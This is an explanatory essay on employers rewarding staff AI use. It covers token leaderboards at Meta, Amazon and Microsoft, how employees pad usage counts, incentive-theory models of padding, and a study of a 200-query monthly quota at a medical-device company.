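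In September 2025, Accenture also outlined the strictest kind of mandate, a restructuring under which it would eventually lay off employees who could not retrain for AI. A token count does not measure the ability to learn, but an employee who dislikes the tools may still want a high count when the firm decides who has retrained.

Some companies have refused to judge employees by how much they use AI. Gilroy Mathew, chief operating officer of the IT services firm UST, told Rediff that UST does not treat AI use as a mandatory performance metric, because counting the tools someone has used rewards superficial adoption. The security company Palo Alto Networks does include AI use in its performance process, but says it judges the collective effect on what teams deliver.

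It is hard to say how common AI mandates are. IT Brew cites a September 2025 survey by AI Resume Builder in which 58% of 1,295 companies required "a certain number of employees" to use AI tools. That wording would include a company of 10,000 people that requires only one small team to use them. AI Resume Builder also has an interest in AI looking indispensable at work. Neeti Sharma, who runs the Indian staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Rediff that only technology and consulting firms were making AI use mandatory, and not at every level.

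Judging employees by how much they use AI still seems to be spreading. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on the future of work, told WBUR that some employers, mostly in technology, already refuse to promote people who do not use AI extensively. In June 2026 the analyst Jake Paul predicted to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, that many large companies would rate employees on "AI fluency" within a year, "with some semblance of usage volume hiding underneath". Employees, like their chief executives, now have to show what AI has achieved. In *Your AI Use Is a Performance Metric Now*, a guide to preparing for a performance review, Rumage (2026) tells employees that they are expected to quantify AI's impact and connect it to business outcomes.

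### Meta's leaderboard

On April 6, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta employees were competing on an internal ranking called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that an employee built the ranking independently. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 people and displayed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Neither CEO Mark Zuckerberg nor chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth made the list.

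Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 708 million per person, which is 24 million per person per day. In the worked example earlier, an agent session of 100 calls sent 10.9 million tokens, so average daily use across all staff, including lawyers and recruiters, equaled about two such sessions per person. Most people presumably used far fewer tokens, and a small group used far more.

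The top user consumed 281 billion tokens in a month, or about 108,000 a second, day and night. If each call sent 480,000 tokens, the average that Peng, Lin and Lee measured at other companies, this person's agents made 13 or 14 calls a minute. Nobody can read replies that fast, so the top user almost certainly had many agents working in parallel. The total would be the same whether they were rewriting a large codebase or repeating steps without making progress.

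Meta engineers told Orosz about waste, and one said that some serious outages seemed to come from careless use of AI, as if the developer responsible cared more about producing a lot of code than about whether the product worked. Another engineer, a longtime employee, suspected that Meta wanted the extra use because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model, but acknowledged that nobody had said so. The theory also fits poorly with a ranking that one employee built unprompted.

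Claudeonomics disappeared on April 8, two days after the report. A notice on the page described it as "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and gave the leak of its data as the reason for closing it. Meta told Fortune that the employee had decided to close it without being asked by the company, but Orosz attributes the removal to Meta and to criticism on social media. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026) quotes a Meta employee who wrote that the energy behind all those tokens "would be comical if it wasn't so tragic". According to The Information, Meta had a separate official dashboard of token use for software engineers, so the company may have continued counting tokens after the public contest ended.

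### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A developer can meet that with a single query a week. The company also had an internal ranking, KiroRank, which awarded badges and scored employees by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, with no limit on how much activity counted. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that people throughout the company could see the ranking.

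The Financial Times reported on May 12, 2026 that some Amazon employees were inflating their AI-use numbers with MeshClaw, an in-house platform for agents that can sort email, send messages and start the release of new code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*, several told the newspaper they still suspected managers of watching the figures, despite Amazon's assurance about reviews. One spoke of "so much pressure to use these tools" and another of "perverse incentives".

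At least one employee had a specific reason for that suspicion. The news site 404 Media spoke to someone who cheated on the leaderboard after management said they were not using AI enough. Tech Newsday reports that management told them this in a performance review. Amazon says it does not require teams to use AI or treat usage as a performance metric, though it monitors tokens to understand costs. Both accounts could be true if the manager was acting alone, but then the company's assurance would have done little to protect that employee.

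Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29, according to Fortune (2026). The company gave more than one explanation. It told staff in its announcement that the project had achieved its aim of making people aware of what AI could do. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that the ranking had begun with good intentions but had pushed up costs as people inflated their token use. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said, as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon told the press that KiroRank was a trial version built by a group of employees and had never been an approved tool. In many of the comments under the announcement, employees asked for the leaderboard back.

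### Microsoft's leaderboard

From January 2026, Microsoft had a ranking that displayed the heaviest individual users of AI to encourage people to experiment. Orosz found that the top five included engineers of the most senior grades, who had generally written little code before. Vice-presidents were in the top ten and top twenty, although they often spend most of the day in meetings. Perhaps AI had let them build things again after years of managing, but their high positions would need explaining if the ranking were treated as a measure of engineering productivity.

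Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* reports that the company's usage dashboards added to the pressure by becoming like a leaderboard for some employees. Several people had costs above $10,000 over 28 days, and one in a department that deals with customers and partners reported about $28,000, or about $1,000 a day.

Microsoft reversed its message in the summer, telling engineers in an email that maximizing AI use was not its goal. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* made the email public. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* names the sender as Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president, and reports that every division had a token budget from July. Employees could still track their own use on an internal dashboard.

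### How employees pad the count

People use "tokenmaxxing" in two senses. The first is when a developer runs as many agents as possible because they expect to produce more software that way. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meant this when he said in May 2026, according to ABC News, that he was excited to see what tokenmaxxing startups would build. The second is padding, or using tokens to look productive.

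The easiest way to use more tokens is to leave an agent running. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees at Meta did this for hours. Shopifreaks reports that others at Meta had agents make meaningless changes to code or used transcription bots to raise their totals. At Amazon, the employee who had been criticized for using too little AI described automating prompts that had nothing to do with their job, and said that speeding this up was "the most fun I've had at work".

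Employees can also pad their AI use by doing real work more slowly. The Microsoft engineer who prototyped a feature only to throw it away also asked AI questions that the internal documentation already answered. The AI looked up the same pages and took ten times as long. The engineer also gave the agent jobs that would have been much faster to do by hand, and it failed at them. In a usage log, all of this would look like ordinary use of AI for work.

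Salesforce engineers told the AI to build products unrelated to their jobs that they would never ship. Many also looked up what their colleagues were spending on AI and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone below the average does this, the average rises. Suppose five engineers spend $150 a month and five spend $250, for an average of $200. If the first five increase their spending to $210, the average becomes $230 and they are below it again.

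A usage requirement may also affect security. Joshua Brown, who heads security at Spektrum Labs, told IT Brew that employees may use AI improperly to get a good review, for example by using tools the company has not approved. Roy Akerman of the security firm Silverfort, who like Brown offered no figures, saw an advantage in mandates like Accenture's because they steer people towards the approved tools.

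The people who admit to padding are all, understandably, anonymous. The best confirmation from a named person comes from Treadwell, an executive with little reason to invent waste at his own company, although the Financial Times got his remarks from people who heard them. Parikh's email shows that Microsoft was concerned about the volume of tokens, but it doesn't show how many of them were padding. Thawar spoke on the record about Shopify, but the view that padding would have been discovered there is Orosz's.

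The evidence is also narrower than the number of articles suggests. Nearly everything about the size of Meta's leaderboard comes from The Information. The Amazon case rests mainly on the Financial Times and 404 Media, and the details about padding at Microsoft and Salesforce come from one engineer at each company who talked to Orosz. These reports are independent and describe the same behaviour, so padding at large technology companies is well established, though its extent is uncertain. Orosz believes that a large part of Meta's token use was senseless, but he bases this on conversations with a few engineers.

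### What the tokens cost

Whether padding costs the employer anything depends on the contract. Tim Fernholz of TechCrunch told WBUR that a company might pay $20 or $25 a month per engineer for a limited number of tokens, then pay by use above the limit. Under such a contract, wasted tokens cost the company extra only above the limit.

Munis calculated that the 281 billion tokens Meta's top user consumed in 30 days might have cost about $1.4 million. That figure assumes $5 per million tokens, the lowest rate for Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

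At the same rate, the 60.2 trillion tokens used by all of Meta's staff would cost $301 million, but the estimate that circulated in April was $900 million. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* (2026) attributes that estimate to public pricing, and the newsletter Engineering Leadership attributes it specifically to the public price of Opus 4.6. Orosz gives the same figure but suggests that discounts could reduce Meta's actual bill to something over $100 million.

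The estimates differ because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. Output, the text that a model writes, costs the most, new input costs less, and re-read context costs the least. Suppose that new input costs $5 per million tokens, output costs five times as much as new input (a common ratio), and re-read context costs a tenth as much as new input. Suppose also that Meta's tokens had the same mix as the sessions analysed in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, with 94.75% re-read context, 0.36% output and the rest new input.

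| Assumption about the 60.2 trillion tokens | Average cost per million | Total at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Half new input, half output | $15.00 | $903 million |
| All new input | $5.00 | $301 million |
| Typical agent mix, with re-read context in the count | $0.81 | $49 million |
| Typical agent mix, with re-read context billed but not in the count | $15.40 | $927 million |

The $900 million estimate is consistent with an even split between input and output tokens. That describes coding agents poorly, since those at JetBrains typically sent about 400 times as many tokens as they received. The estimate could still be roughly right by accident. If the dashboard left out re-read context, Meta would also have paid for many uncounted tokens, bringing the total to $927 million. If the dashboard included it, the total at list prices is about $49 million, which is less than Orosz's lower figure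 even before any discount. By the same reasoning, the top user may have cost about $230,000 rather than $1.4 million.

The accuracy of these totals depends on the assumed mix, which comes from a few dozen sessions. The totals also assume that everyone used Opus 4.6, but some employees probably used cheaper models. Meta's discount is not public. To get from $900 million to $100 million by discount alone, Meta would have needed a discount of almost 90%.

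OpenAI's heaviest user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March 2026, more than three times the weekly rate of Meta's top user. LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing is the new lines of code* compares that to 30 copies of the English Wikipedia, and mentions an Anthropic employee who used $150,000 worth of Claude Code in a month. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own models, so they pay for computing but not list prices.

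Companies that buy their tokens can face large bills even when each employee's use is moderate. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain gave ABC News the example of a business with 20,000 developers who each use $200 of tokens a month, which totals $4 million a month. Wang also said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At that pace, the business's bill would reach $256 million a month after a year, so this growth could not have lasted long.

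Padding may also mislead the companies that build data centres. Tom's Hardware points out that a technology company counts its own staff's tokens in the same usage data as those of paying customers, and relies on these data when it orders chips and power years ahead. The number of people who use AI is a fairly reliable guide to future demand, but the amount each person uses can fall as soon as their employer stops rewarding it.

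### Whether leaderboards helped people learn

The best case for leaderboards comes from Shopify, which built the first one Orosz knows of, in 2025. Coding tools were weaker then, and many developers had little reason to change how they worked. The ranking encouraged them to try the tools and showed them which colleagues were already getting a lot out of them. Thawar talked to the people at the top about what they were doing, since someone who spends $1,000 a month might be building something others could learn from. Orosz thinks these conversations would probably have exposed and embarrassed anyone who was padding their usage. Thawar also found cost per token more useful to look at than total spending, because the developers with the most expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work.

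Shopify has since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that employees do not compete for the top place. When an employee's spending jumps within a day, Shopify also cuts off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional. This has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems.

Orosz says Microsoft's ranking also started well, and Amazon said KiroRank had done its job because AI use was now widespread. But the tools improved a great deal between 2025 and mid-2026, and companies of all kinds used them more. To know what a leaderboard contributed, a company would have to compare teams that had one with similar teams that did not. The executives who credit their leaderboards have not described such a comparison.

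Token counts also don't distinguish employees who learned something from those who padded their usage. Two engineers who each use 500 million tokens in a month would tie on a leaderboard, even if one had agents move an old payment system to a new programming language and the other had them summarize documentation overnight. A manager can ask them, as Thawar does, but a half-hour conversation with each of the 250 people on Meta's list would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks.

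Asking the top users would also miss much of the padding. The Microsoft engineer wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI, not to get onto the leaderboard, and the Salesforce engineers aimed just above the average. Such people are in the middle of the ranking, where nobody is checking. Minimums like Salesforce's give more employees a reason to pad their use this way, as do quotas like the 200 queries a month that a medical-device company required.

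Paul, the analyst who spoke to SHRM, thinks companies should evaluate adoption, meaning whether people use AI at all, differently from performance measures such as tokens per quarter. A company can measure adoption by counting how many people used the tools this week, as Amazon's 80% target does, without ranking anyone. Elliott compared usage requirements to return-to-office rules after the pandemic, when employers counted days of attendance. In both cases, he said, people work to meet the metric, and the employer gets activity that may not change the business.

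## Why rewarding AI use produces padding

Decades before companies counted tokens, management scholars and economists explained why people pad a count. Steven Kerr's essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collects examples from organizations. Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted professors for their research. An insurance company hoped its staff would pay claims accurately but judged them partly by the number of complaints. Customers usually complained only when they were paid too little, so the staff learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr blamed the rewards, not the character of the people who responded to them.

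A company that rewards AI use is in much the same position as the insurer, because it hopes for better or cheaper work but rewards queries or tokens. Nearly every measure of office work misses something, though, and companies still have to reward people somehow. Economists after Kerr therefore asked how strong a reward should be, given what the measure misses.

### When a job has several tasks

Rewarding one task draws attention away from others, so the harder those others are to measure, the weaker the reward should be. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

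The same can happen to a developer who divides the week between writing features, which the company counts, and reviewing colleagues' code, which it does not. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if the count is accurate, the best reward for another hour on features is

*B₁ − sB₂*

where *B₁* is what that hour is worth to the company, *B₂* is what an hour of review is worth, and *s* is how many hours of review the developer gives up for it. If an hour on features is worth $60, an hour of review is worth $100 and *s* is one half, the reward should be $10. If every hour on features displaces a full hour of review, the formula gives −$40, and the company should not reward features at all. A noisy count calls for a weaker reward still, because the developer's pay would then depend partly on luck.

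Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which a fixed wage is the best contract, even though one part of the job is easy to measure. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but cannot measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the contract includes a bonus for speed, the builder spends all the time on speed, because care earns no bonus. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide the time as the owner prefers. This result assumes that people will do some work without a specific reward, which seems reasonable for salaried engineers. Most review code without a bonus for each review, but a token target gives them a reason to spend that time elsewhere.

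### When the count rises for the wrong reasons

A measure can also fail within a single task. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that a measure is a good basis for rewards only if the actions that raise it are also the ones that create value. A count that follows value closely when nobody is trying to raise it can still be a poor thing to reward, which is Goodhart's law from the employee's side.

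In Baker's model, employees know something that their managers don't, such as which jobs suit AI. Suppose that on half of an engineer's jobs an hour with an AI agent is worth 6 to the company, and on the other half it is worth nothing. Using the agent for *e* hours on a job costs the engineer *e*²/2 in effort. Leaving aside the price of the tokens, the best reward per unit of the count is

*average of (value per hour × count per hour) / average of (count per hour)²*

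If an hour on either kind of job adds one unit to the count, the best reward is 3. If an hour on the unsuitable jobs instead adds three units, because the agent keeps failing and trying again, the best reward falls to 0.6, since the company would mostly be paying for failed attempts.

### A model of padding

Padding goes further than choosing the wrong jobs, because employees raise the count with work nobody needs. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this possibility in a footnote. If people can manipulate a measure and doing so wastes resources, the best reward balances that waste against the extra real work it encourages. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this balance.

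An employee makes *u* useful queries a month and *p* padded ones. The company cannot tell them apart, so it rewards the total at a rate of *b* per query. The reward might be money, a better review or simply a safer job. The employee's payoff is

*θu − u²/2 − p²/(2k) + b(u + p)*

The first two terms are the employee's own net benefit from useful queries. Each one helps less than the last, and without a reward the employee stops at *u = θ*. The third term is the effort of padding, where *k* measures how easy padding is. With a reward, the employee continues until one more query of either kind would cost as much effort as it earns, so

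*u = θ + b* and *p = kb*

Each useful query is also worth *v* to the company, for example because a customer gets an answer sooner, and every query costs the company *c*. The reward itself drops out of the total, since the employee receives whatever the company gives. The total surplus for the two of them is

*(v + θ)u − u²/2 − p²/(2k) − c(u + p)*

Raising *b* by a small amount adds useful queries and *k* times as many padded ones. At the margin, a useful query adds *v − b − c* to the surplus and a padded one subtracts *b + c*. The company should stop raising the reward when the gain from the useful queries no longer covers the loss from the padded ones, which happens at

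*b = v/(1 + k) − c*

If this is negative, the best reward is zero. The table shows the results for *θ* = 2, *v* = 6 and *c* = 1.

| Reward (*b*) | Ease of padding (*k*) | Useful queries | Padded queries | Counted use | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0 |

Without a reward, the employee makes too few useful queries because they ignore what each one is worth to the company. With a reward of 2, they make two more useful queries, which add 8 to the surplus however easy padding is. When *k* is 1, they also make two padded queries, which subtract 2 in effort and 2 in fees, so the surplus rises from 12 to 16. When *k* is 5, they make ten padded queries, which subtract 10 in effort and 10 in fees, so the surplus falls from 12 to zero. By the formula, the best reward is 2 in the first case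 and zero in the second.

A dashboard would rank these outcomes in the opposite order. Counted use triples when *k* is 1 and rises sevenfold when *k* is 5, so the rollout that destroyed the surplus looks more successful. All three rewarded employees in the table do the same amount of useful work, so their counts differ only because of padding, and the surplus is 2 lower for each extra counted query.

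Real employees also differ in how much use they have for AI. Someone with *θ* = 10 and *k* = 1 would reach the same count of 14 at the same reward, with 12 useful queries and a surplus of 104. A manager who saw only the counts could not tell this person from the one whose surplus is zero.

How easily a measure can be padded depends on what the company counts. *k* is probably much higher for tokens, which an agent can use unattended, than for queries that someone has to type. AI may also make other measures easier to pad. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models a contest in which people divide their effort between creative work, which depends on expertise, and routine work, which raises their scores without requiring expertise. As AI gets better at the routine work, scores eventually stop distinguishing experts from everyone else. The paper finds support for its model in nearly 1,500 scripts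 from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions.

A company can also try to lower *k*. If a manager's occasional questions about what people did with their tokens cut *k* from 5 to 1, the company could introduce a reward of 2 and raise the surplus from 12 to 16. The questions would be worth asking as long as they cost less than 4 per employee each month.

### Quotas

Many companies set a quota instead of rewarding each query, so the reward stops once the employee reaches it. Suppose the quota is ten queries. An employee who would otherwise make two has a reason to make ten but not eleven. Someone who needs fifteen for their work makes fifteen regardless. The model therefore predicts that counts will cluster at the quota. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern at the medical-device company that required 200 queries a month.

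Tax returns show a similar pattern. Emmanuel Saez's *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010) found American incomes clustered around the point where a tax credit for low earners stops rising, but only among the self-employed. They report much of their own income, so they can adjust the figure more easily than employees, whose employers report their wages.

If the company punishes anyone below the quota, employees compare the punishment with the effort of meeting the quota. In the model, the employee who would otherwise make two queries needs eight more. Making them takes 16 units of effort when *k* is 1 but only about 5 when *k* is 5 and padding is easy. A punishment equivalent to 10 units of effort would therefore make this person comply only in the second case, where fewer than two of the eight extra queries would be useful. If nearly everyone meets a company's quota, the quota may be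 easy to pad.

### Why an unofficial metric still matters

Employees can pad their AI use even when no bonus or written rule rewards it. Some Amazon staff did so even though the company told them that token use would not affect their reviews. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) explains how a measure can shape behaviour when no contract mentions it. In the model, employers see a person's output in each period, which is the sum of talent, effort and luck. They set later wages by how talented they think the person is. Extra effort today raises later wages by making the person look more talented.

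Employees are then "trapped", in Holmstrom's word, like Stein's executives, because employers expect the extra effort and subtract it, so anyone who makes less effort looks less able. In the padding model, if managers expect everyone to pad by ten queries, they read a count of 14 as four useful queries. An honest employee who makes four useful queries and doesn't pad has a count ten lower than managers expect for that amount of useful work.

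The pressure is greatest when employers know least about someone. Suppose a manager gives their first impression of a new employee as much weight as one month of figures. The manager would then move their estimate halfway toward the first month's count, a third of the way toward the second month's, and only a thirteenth of the way toward the twelfth's. This fits the engineer who padded token use at Microsoft. According to Gergely Orosz, the engineer was fairly new there and worried about job security.

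Long-serving employees may not be much safer, though. A manager who has known an engineer for ten years may still not know how well that engineer works with AI. Holmstrom also shows that if ability keeps changing, employers never finish learning about it and the incentive to impress them never disappears. Skill with AI may keep changing in this way, since the tools change every few months. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics but leaves the results qualitatively unchanged.

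Career concerns can be good for a company when they lead to useful effort, and in Holmstrom's basic model all effort adds to output. Padding is closer to his example of students who work hard for grades at a school that teaches them nothing productive. They do the work because the grades help them get jobs, but it is a pure waste for society.

To discourage padding, a company has to do more than leave token counts out of its review forms. In the padding model, *b* is what the employee expects to gain from another query. An employee who sees a one in four chance that the count will matter, and who would then gain 8 per query, behaves as if the company had promised 2 per query. Amazon's decision to hide individual figures from teammates left most of this incentive in place, because managers could still see them. Hiding the figures from managers too would remove more of the incentive, but it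 would also make it harder to notice who needs help with the tools.

### The case for some reward

The padding model assumes employees already know how to use AI. Someone who doesn't has to spend time learning before benefiting, and may never start. With the numbers in the table and no reward, an employee who has learned the tools gains 2 a month from them, while the company gains 10. If the time and frustration of learning amount to a loss of 12 for the employee, the employee's gains take six months to make up for it, though the company's gains would do so in a little over one.

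DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams work, makes a similar case for leaderboards in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*. It considers them a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant developers to explore the tools. It adds that adoption is necessary for impact but does not guarantee it.

This is an argument for a temporary reward. A single payment of 12, or the equivalent in paid time to learn, would cover the learning cost. A permanent reward of 2 per query would destroy that much surplus every month if *k* is 5. Employees can also pad first use by typing one question and never returning, but that wastes far less than padding every month. Gong and colleagues point out that a target can also be too low to get people past the initial costs of experimenting.

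Colleagues also benefit from what one person learns. An engineer who works out how to make an agent test its own changes can show the whole team, but has little reason to count the team's gain when deciding whether to experiment. In the model, this shared benefit raises *v*, the value of a useful query to the company. If *v* is 9 instead of 6, the best reward when *k* is 5 rises from zero to 0.5, and that reward adds less than 1 to the surplus. When *k* is 1, the best reward rises from 2 to 3.5. Shared learning is therefore a good reason to reward AI use where padding is hard, but it justifies only a very small reward where padding is easy. A company could also reward the sharing directly, such as by crediting people who teach their colleagues a method that works.

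### What the model leaves out

The model overstates the benefit of rewards by treating the effort of padding as separate from the effort of real work, so a higher reward always brings more useful queries. In practice, both take hours from the same day. If padding displaces code review or conversations with customers, a reward can reduce useful work, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder.

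It also draws too sharp a line between useful and padded queries, since some that look like padding in a log may be useful checks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, had language models play employees who supervise an AI agent. They told some to keep asking for more work and others to get a correct result using few tokens. On a set of software repairs, the two groups succeeded about equally often, at 48.8% and 48.2%, but the persistent group used 21,100 tokens per task and the other group 9,400. On the hardest repairs, the persistent group succeeded 39.8% of the time and the other group 25.0%. In one case, a persistent supervisor's extra question about compatibility led the agent to fix a fault that the supervisor in the other group had accepted.

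These simulations show the downsides of excessive use, but not whether rewards cause it, because the instructions told the simulated employees how to behave. When Xu and colleagues gave them only the objective, without instructions on when to continue, they found no reliable difference.

They also simulated a company that kept the employees who used the most tokens and replaced the rest. That company produced slightly less value than one that kept the employees with the most verified work per dollar ($7,802 against $8,228), and its costs were almost four times as high. Real companies that promote and retain people by token use could end up with wasteful habits even if nobody pads on purpose.

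The model covers a single month. Over a longer period, employees find easier ways to pad and teach them to each other, so *k* rises and a reward that worked at first may start to do harm. Managers also learn to recognize padding and can change the target.

In the model, a reward also leaves people's own interest in AI unchanged. But an engineer who enjoys trying out new tools may enjoy it less once it becomes a monthly obligation. If a reward of 2 lowered *θ* from 2 to 1, the employee would make three useful queries instead of four, and the number of padded queries would stay the same. With *k* at 1, the surplus would then be 9.5, less than the 12 the company had without the reward.

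Finally, managers in the model see only a number, whereas real managers can also read an engineer's code, ask colleagues about it and disregard a count that makes no sense. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr's essay, argues that much accounting and control research since 1975 has reduced reward systems to incentive pay and neglected other ways of influencing behaviour. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study what happens when employers combine managers' judgements with objective measures. A reward based on judgement is a promise that no court can enforce, so it works only if the employer gains more from keeping the relationship going than from breaking the promise. A more accurate objective measure can make the relationship more valuable and the promise therefore more credible. Employees who do not believe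 the promise still have a reason to pad whatever the company counts.

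## What happened when a company required 200 AI queries a month

The reports of padding at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rely largely on a few anonymous employees. Gong and colleagues had much better evidence. Their data included the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees of a Chinese medical-device company sent to an AI assistant between March and December 2025. They could also compare a high quota with a lower one, because the company halved its quota that summer and some branches were slow to adopt the change.

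### The quota

The company, which the researchers call MedTech Corp, makes devices for treating heart and vascular disease and employs about 9,000 people. On March 1, 2025, it gave all employees outside production an assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. The assistant ran on language models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes. After a month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

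On March 31 the CEO's office ordered these employees to make at least 200 queries a month, or nine to ten per working day. Anyone who fell short would get a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if it happened repeatedly. In an earlier account of the same company, *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, Gong, Li and Pu (2026) add that the warning applied only to people with fewer than 180 queries.

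By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The quota started everywhere on the same day, so the researchers had no comparison group without one. Still, the quota is probably why use tripled in a single month after a weak start.

However, a first use can be a single query, and after three months 41% of employees still had not asked the assistant anything, although the rules called for a warning and then a fine. In the average branch, only about a third of employees came within 20 queries of the quota in any month. Gong and colleagues do not report how many people the company fined. Local personnel offices enforced the quota, and some may not have tried very hard.

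### How employees met it

Hardly anyone went far beyond 200 queries. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% made exactly 200 queries and 95% made 220 or fewer. Economic theory predicts this kind of clustering around quotas. The cluster's position at 200 is odd, though, because 180 queries were enough to avoid a warning. Employees may not have known about the allowance, or may have preferred to be safe.

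Many employees also left their queries until late in the month. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month, and 7 to 8% in the last few days. For someone making 200 queries, that would mean about six a day at first and 15 a day at the end.

To see what employees were asking, the researchers used another DeepSeek model to sort each query into one of three categories. They gave the model the query, the employee's position, branch and department, and the company's line of business. They left out the date and which quota applied, so that these could not bias the sorting towards one period.

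- Clearly work-related queries concerned the employee's duties or the company's business. In one example, a complaints specialist asked what to do first after a foreign customer reported that a batch of a drug ingredient was the wrong colour.
- Generic queries, such as a question about a spreadsheet, could help with work but had no link to the person's particular job. They made up only about 3% of the total.
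- Personal or off-task queries included requests for a bridegroom's speech and a fourth-grade logic puzzle. Another employee asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer destroys its omega-3.

Separately, the researchers marked a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already made that month. Under the 200-query quota, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The researchers count the rest as high quality. This section calls them "useful", although nobody checked whether employees used the answers.

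Three people sorted a random sample of 1,000 queries into the same categories the model had used. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the model scored 0.815 against the human majority, and the humans scored 0.872 among themselves. The model applied the categories much as a person would. But the judges saw the same text and job details as the model, so they could not tell any better than it could why an employee had asked.

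The 31% figure probably leaves out a good deal of padding. The definition of a repeated question doesn't include an old question with one word changed. The model also had instructions to treat a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so a query containing only the name of a heart valve could count as useful.

Other features of the method make the figure too high. An employee may repeat a question in the hope of a better answer, and someone who asks about fish may be learning how to use the assistant. The model also judged each message alone, so it could misread a follow-up such as "make it shorter". In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their model other messages from the same conversation to avoid this problem. They estimate that 82 to 89% of chat use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is for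 work and about 10% is personal, so some personal use is normal. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Counts and colleagues did not count repeated queries as a separate kind of waste.

The timing of repeated queries is better evidence of padding than the content of any one query. People who repeat queries to retry them or out of curiosity should do so throughout the month, but Gong and colleagues found that repetition was concentrated near the deadline. It also fell when the quota was lowered, although the assistant had not changed.

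### How the researchers measured the effect of a lower quota

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the quota to 100 without looking at what people were asking the AI. The CEO's office had announced the original quota in a formal notice but sent only a memo about the change, which some branches took as an order and others as a guideline that needed confirmation. The researchers studied 42 of the company's 46 branches, leaving out four very small ones. Nineteen adopted the lower quota in July and eight more did by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old one through the end of the year.

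This allowed the researchers to use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose employees at a branch that switched in July went from 110 queries a month to 75. Some of that fall of 35 might have happened anyway, perhaps because people take holidays in July. If employees at a branch that kept the old quota went from 90 to 85, the holidays explain a fall of 5, and the estimated effect of the lower quota is

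*(75 − 110) − (85 − 90) = −30*

The comparison assumes that the branches would have changed by the same amount if neither had switched, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers can't observe how a branch that switched would have changed if it hadn't, so they can only look for signs that the assumption is wrong.

With 42 branches and ten months, Gong and colleagues made all such comparisons at once by fitting the equation

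*Y = α + λ + βL + ε*

Here *Y* is an employee's number of queries in a month, *α* is that employee's usual level, and *λ* is the effect of company-wide factors that month. *L* is 1 if the employee's branch had the lower quota and 0 otherwise, *β* is the effect of the lower quota, and *ε* is the remaining variation. Because each employee has their own *α*, having many AI enthusiasts in one branch does not distort the result unless their enthusiasm changes.

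Because branches switched at different times, the standard calculation can use a branch that has already switched as a comparison for branches that switch later. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain that such comparisons can mislead when the effect differs between branches or changes over time, and in extreme cases can give the wrong sign. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a newer method that avoids these comparisons.

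### What changed

| Monthly outcome per employee | Main estimate | 95% interval | Newer method | Separate trend for each branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 | −31.4 | −32.0 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 | −26.7 | −23.3 |
| Useful queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 | −4.7 | −8.7 |
| Sales (salespeople only) | +7% | +1% to +15% | +8% | +8% |

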